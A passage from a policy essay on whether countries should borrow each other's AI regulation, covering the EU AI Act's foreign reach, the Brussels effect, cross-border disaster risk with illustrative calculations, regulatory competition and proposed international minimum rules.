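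Suppose five countries host frontier developers. In four of them, good rules keep the yearly chance of a disaster at 1%. The fifth has weak rules and a chance of 10%. The chance of at least one disaster somewhere is 1 minus the product of each country's chance of avoiding one.

| Yearly risk in the five countries | Calculation | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 1%, one at 10% | 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90 | 13.5% |
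| All at 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ | 4.9% |
| Four at 0%, one at 10% | 1 − 0.90 | 10% |

If the fifth country copied the others' rules and they worked equally well there, the joint chance would fall by almost two thirds, from 13.5% to 4.9%. The four careful countries could not achieve this alone, even by eliminating their own risk. A sixth country with no frontier developer would not change either figure by copying the best law word for word, although its people share the danger. It would do better to put the effort into protecting its hospitals and power stations.

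The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a disaster in one country doesn't change the chance of one in another. But developers use similar methods and may share the same faults. At the extreme, anything that caused a disaster in a careful country would also cause one in the careless country. The chance of a disaster in at least one country would then be 10% with the weak rules and 1% without them. The totals change a good deal, but bringing the fifth country into line lowers the risk by about nine percentage points either way.

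Borrowing is therefore more urgent for AI than for schools, but only for rules on frontier developers and only in countries that have them. Whether another country borrows also matters more to the lender. Shanghai lost nothing when England declined to copy its timetable, whereas the four careful countries have a strong interest in what the fifth does. Rules on how AI is used are closer to schooling, since a biased hiring tool in Warsaw mainly harms job seekers there.

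### The foreign reach of the EU AI Act

Volkswagen's plant in Puebla, Mexico, doesn't have to follow Germany's Vocational Training Act, but a company with no physical presence in Europe can have duties under the EU AI Act (*Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act*, National Law Review, 2026). The Act applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, and to providers and deployers elsewhere if somebody uses the system's output in the EU.

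Whether the Act applies depends on where people use the applicants' scores, regardless of the applicants' citizenship. It does not cover the recruitment agency in Medellín when the agency scores applicants for a shop in Bogotá. If a hotel group in Madrid pays the agency to score applicants for jobs in Spain, the Act applies, and from December 2027 the agency will have to meet the Act's duties for high-risk systems even if Colombia still has no AI law.

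The Act can also affect companies indirectly. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), which compares four African countries, describes European customers who write audit clauses into their contracts or want evidence of good AI governance before they place an order. A bank may face questions from its supervisor even when it is unclear whether the Act applies. The hotel group in Madrid could therefore ask the Medellín agency for its test results now, before the legal duties begin.

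Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* treats this foreign scope as one of four "Brussels effects" that people tend to confuse. The distinction matters for judging the evidence, because a company that follows the Act for its European customers is obeying a law that binds it. The de facto Brussels effect begins when the company gives the same version of its product to customers in countries where it has no such duty.

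### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, forecast how far this would happen, two years before the Act became law. They reasoned that it requires the EU's rule to be stricter than the rules elsewhere, and the company to decide to stay in Europe and then find one version cheaper than two. Whether one version is cheaper depends on the rule. Suppose the Lisbon company that makes the hiring tool faces these invented yearly costs.

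| EU rule | Cost of following it abroad too | Cost of a separate version for abroad | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for bias while developing the tool | €150,000 | €400,000 | One version |
| Tell applicants that AI is in use | €20,000 | €2,000 | Two versions |
| Do not read employees' emotions | €900,000 in lost sales | €300,000 | Two versions |

Checking for bias affects how the company develops the tool, so skipping the check abroad would mean maintaining two versions. A notice is a line of text that the company can switch off. A ban removes a feature that customers in other countries may still want to buy.

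On this reasoning, Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and some legal software. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, because lending markets are more regional. They expected a very weak effect from notices and little from bans. They also assumed that the EU would write and enforce rules skilfully, an assumption that looks optimistic now that its technical standards have arrived late.

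Most of the evidence since then concerns companies' written statements, which are easier to study than their products. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed disclosures from 2,973 companies. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the companies that cite the Act are headquartered outside the EU, and concludes that nearly half have no legal obligation to follow it. That doesn't follow, because the Act binds foreign companies that sell in the EU, as the article later explains.

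The 47% is also a share of a small group. Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act. About 96 foreign companies therefore cited it, or 3% of the sample. Nearly 40% of them are in information technology and 35% are American, so many of them probably have European customers. The study is better evidence that the Act covers companies abroad than that companies adopt its rules by choice.

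Some companies also appear to limit their compliance with European rules to Europe. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, notes that some American firms met earlier EU digital laws by redesigning only their European services. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and found that OpenAI had a separate one for Europe. This concerns privacy law more than the AI Act, but it illustrates how easily a company can confine a rule to Europe when the rule requires only a document.

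The FII Institute, an investment organisation, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and UK reported delayed launches and a third had removed features to comply with regulation. A company that removes a feature only in Europe is maintaining two versions of its product. The AI Act cannot be the only cause of these problems, because it is not British law. Firms that dislike regulation also have a reason to report problems.

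Notices may have spread further than the 2022 forecast suggested, partly because California now requires them too. Since January 2026, companies offering companion chatbots there have had to say clearly that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* finds California's transparency rules strikingly similar to the EU's and suggests that companies could run one compliance programme for both. A company that needs the notice in both places has less reason to switch it off elsewhere, though the similarity does not prove that California copied Europe.

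The main part of the forecast is still untested. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the largest effect from the duties on high-risk AI systems, which the EU has postponed. Until those duties apply in Europe, few companies will have a compliant version to sell elsewhere.

The Act's reach makes copying easier for a borrowing country, because companies that already comply will find a second, similar law cheap to follow. They may lobby for it so that local competitors have the same costs, though Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation where this had demonstrably happened, a scheme for environmental audits. The Act's reach also makes copying less valuable if people in the borrowing country already get the safer product. But a job applicant in Bogotá may benefit only because one version is cheaper for the company than two. If the company changes its mind, the applicant has no right to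 complain and no Colombian office to complain to.

### No league table for AI laws

Researchers could use test scores to judge what England gained from Shanghai's teaching methods, but nobody has a comparable measure of which AI laws worked. This makes it harder to choose which laws to borrow. The problem is worst for laws meant to prevent the most serious dangers, because disasters are too rare to show whether a law prevents them.

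In the example of the five countries, the careless country has a 59% chance of avoiding a disaster for five years, and each careful country has a 95% chance. After five quiet years, both kinds of government could truthfully report that nothing had gone wrong, so a parliament looking for a model would have learned very little about which law to copy.

Smaller incidents are more common, but counting them can mislead because a law that requires companies to report incidents also increases the number on record. If one country records 40 incidents and its neighbour records five, the neighbour may be safer, or its companies may just be reporting fewer of their incidents.

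International bodies also have many ideas of what a good result would be. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, studied 13 documents from the EU, the OECD, the G20, the Council of Europe and the United Nations, including UNESCO. They found 157 concepts and used them to identify ten broad themes of success. Eight of the documents came from the EU, so a more balanced collection might produce a different list, but probably not a single measure as simple as a mathematics score.

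Even compliance is difficult to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. California's frontier law relies on such published frameworks. They may have improved since the law took effect, but a state that wants to know whether the law works first has to find out whether companies did what they promised.

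Technical tests cannot yet fill the gap either. The AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

The outlook is better for rules on how AI is used. Regulators in ten countries could run the same paired-application test on the hiring tools sold there and publish the average penalty applicants receive for a gap in employment. Countries could then compare results, as they do with PISA scores. The comparison would share PISA's weaknesses, since a low penalty might be due to the law, the companies or local hiring habits, but a country considering borrowing the law would at least have a result to investigate.

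Without such results, parliaments are likely to borrow from a country because of its prestige, language or trade. Externalisation also becomes easier, because a minister can cite a foreign AI law as a success and the opposition has no figures to dispute this.

### Copying a law that keeps changing

The way children learn long division changes slowly, so a ministry that takes five years to copy a teaching method still gets roughly the method it chose. AI regulation can change faster. The AI Act as it stands in late 2026 differs considerably from the European Commission's proposal, on which Siegmann and Anderljung based their forecast.

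| | April 2021 proposal | Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Three kinds | Nine |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Documentation and copyright duties, plus safety duties for the most powerful |
| Data for high-risk systems | "Free of errors and complete" | Free of errors as far as possible |
| Maximum fine for a banned use | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
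| Maximum fine for most high-risk breaches | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |

A legislature that copied the proposal would have missed the rules on general-purpose models and required perfect data, which no company has. The later changes were mostly improvements, so a country that waited could have borrowed a better law. But that country would have had no AI law when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

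Specialists can also lose track of when rules take effect. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, published in October 2026, includes important high-risk requirements among the rules that began to apply that August. But the EU had already delayed the main high-risk deadline by sixteen months, as Brinsa (2026) explained in September in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*. An African company that followed the study's timetable would be rushing to prepare for duties that did not yet apply.

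The technology can also make a rule look misjudged while other countries are still copying it. The FII Institute notes that the Act treated chatbots outside the high-risk areas as typical lower-risk products, but that they have since become a focus of public concern in the United States and elsewhere.

Governments may also copy in haste. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, suggests that one headline-making failure, such as a death caused by a self-driving vehicle, could send politicians to the Act for an "off-the-shelf" template. This would fit Phillips and Ochs's account of borrowing, in which a crisis at home makes another country's policy attractive. Because AI changes faster than a school subject such as long division, the template may be out of date by the time the new law takes effect.

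### A dozen companies and twenty thousand schools

Many borrowed school policies fail at the implementation stage, which could be much easier for a frontier-developer law because only a few compliance departments have to understand it. Such a law has to influence perhaps a dozen companies, while England's mathematics policy had to change what teachers did in thousands of primary schools. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a frontier safety framework, more than half of them in 2025.

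Most countries that borrow AI regulation would have to apply it to foreign developers, which can stop selling there, whereas a school can't leave the country to avoid a new curriculum. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in a small country, and a new law there requires an audit costing $3 million. The developer will probably withdraw, and the country will lose the product without making anybody safer. If ten such countries required the same audit and accepted the same report, the developer would earn $20 million a year from them and would probably pay for the audit. Small countries therefore gain more from borrowing AI regulation together than separately, which is not generally true of reading schemes.

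Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that a few large companies will dominate AI as they have dominated internet platforms. If that is right, a law written for a dozen known developers could miss a new one, especially if it releases a model that anyone can download. Rules on how AI is used still have to reach thousands of employers, banks and hospitals, so the lessons from schools about training and inspection apply to those rules with little change.

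### Competing for data centres

Competition between countries usually encourages education ministers to copy a more successful school system. AI ministers may instead feel pressure to copy the country with the fewest rules, for fear of losing data centres and start-ups to it. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, gives this rivalry as one reason why Europe has less influence over AI than it had over privacy. The United States and China use subsidies and export controls to get ahead, and many smaller countries want their own AI companies, with models trained on their own languages. Crum adds that the American government has opposed the EU's enforcement of its digital laws.

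Competition can stop governments from adopting a rule they all want. In a simple example, two neighbouring countries are each deciding whether to require safety audits. The audits are worth 4 points to a country's people, but if only one country requires them, a data centre worth 6 points moves from that country to the other.

| Points for the first country | Neighbour requires audits | Neighbour does not |
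|---|---|---|
| It requires audits | 4 | −2 |
| It does not | 6 | 0 |

The first country is 2 points better off without audits, whatever the neighbour does. The same is true for the neighbour, so neither requires audits and both get 0, when each could have had 4 if both had required them.

The result depends on how much the data centre is worth. If it were worth only 3 points, each country would do better to require audits whatever its neighbour did. Investors also care about electricity, chips and skilled staff, so a modest audit may not change their plans. Regulation can also help to attract business. Crum argues that AI companies cannot guarantee on their own that their products deserve trust, and that public rules give customers some of the confidence they need. Much of the case that AI rules drive investment away rests on what companies say about themselves, so a government should be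 cautious about weakening a law on that basis. But competition makes a strict law harder to borrow whenever ministers believe that investment will move, even if they are wrong.

### Common minimum rules and local experiments

Competition for investment and the danger that crosses borders both give countries reason to adopt common rules. But without a measure of outcomes, nobody yet knows which rules are best, which is a reason to let countries try different ones. Crum favours "experimentalist governance", in which countries share broad goals, choose their own methods, watch each other's results and copy selectively. This would avoid committing the world to the AI Act before anyone has seen its high-risk procedure work.

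Crum's approach depends on countries being able to see how well their policies work. If Korea, Brazil and the EU regulate hiring tools differently but nobody tests the tools, they can't learn which policy works better. Local variation is therefore most useful for rules on hiring, lending and similar uses, where countries can share a test and a failed rule mostly harms people in the country that chose it. It is much less useful for frontier models, because a year without incidents shows little about whether a rule works, and a failure may harm everyone.

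A danger of common rules for frontier models is that a bad rule would apply everywhere. Suppose all five countries in the earlier example replaced their laws with one uniform rule. If it worked, every country's risk would be 1% and the joint chance 4.9%. If it failed, every country's risk would be 10% and the joint chance 41%. The joint chance is now 13.5%, so the uniform rule would lower it on average only if the rule's chance of failing were below about 24%.

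A common minimum is safer than a uniform rule. The four careful countries would keep their stricter laws, so the joint chance would stay at 13.5% if the minimum failed and fall to 4.9% if it worked. The weakness is political, because companies can argue that anything stricter than the agreed minimum is unnecessary, and the careful countries may then relax their laws.

Two proposals from late 2026 could become such a minimum. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety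 Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that federal legislation could follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord can help other countries because the United States hosts many of the leading developers. If those companies make their models safer at home, people in Kenya benefit without a Kenyan law. But no Chinese or European developer has signed, and the commitments are voluntary. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies had kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI content and worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The poor record on securing weights is worrying because anyone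 who steals them can run the model outside any company's controls.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" for governments, which Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it.

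Reporting and independent checks could become minimum rules fairly soon, since California, New York and Illinois already have laws that negotiators could borrow from. A rule requiring human control is harder to write while the AI Security Institute has no proof that current methods will keep working. The last guardrail is too broad to enforce as it stands.

The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so the compact could cover most of the countries where a careless developer is likely to be. Getting them to agree will be difficult. Crum recalls that China and every EU member state supported a statement on AI issued by governments in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Even governments that sign an agreement may not be bound by it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding AI treaty for signature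 in September 2024. The EU and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but Golpayegani and colleagues report that none had ratified it, so it did not bind any of them.

Burnham has also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which a government with few specialists might find more useful than another declaration. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. To work as a minimum, the standards would have to specify what developers must test, who may check the results and how soon developers must report an incident.
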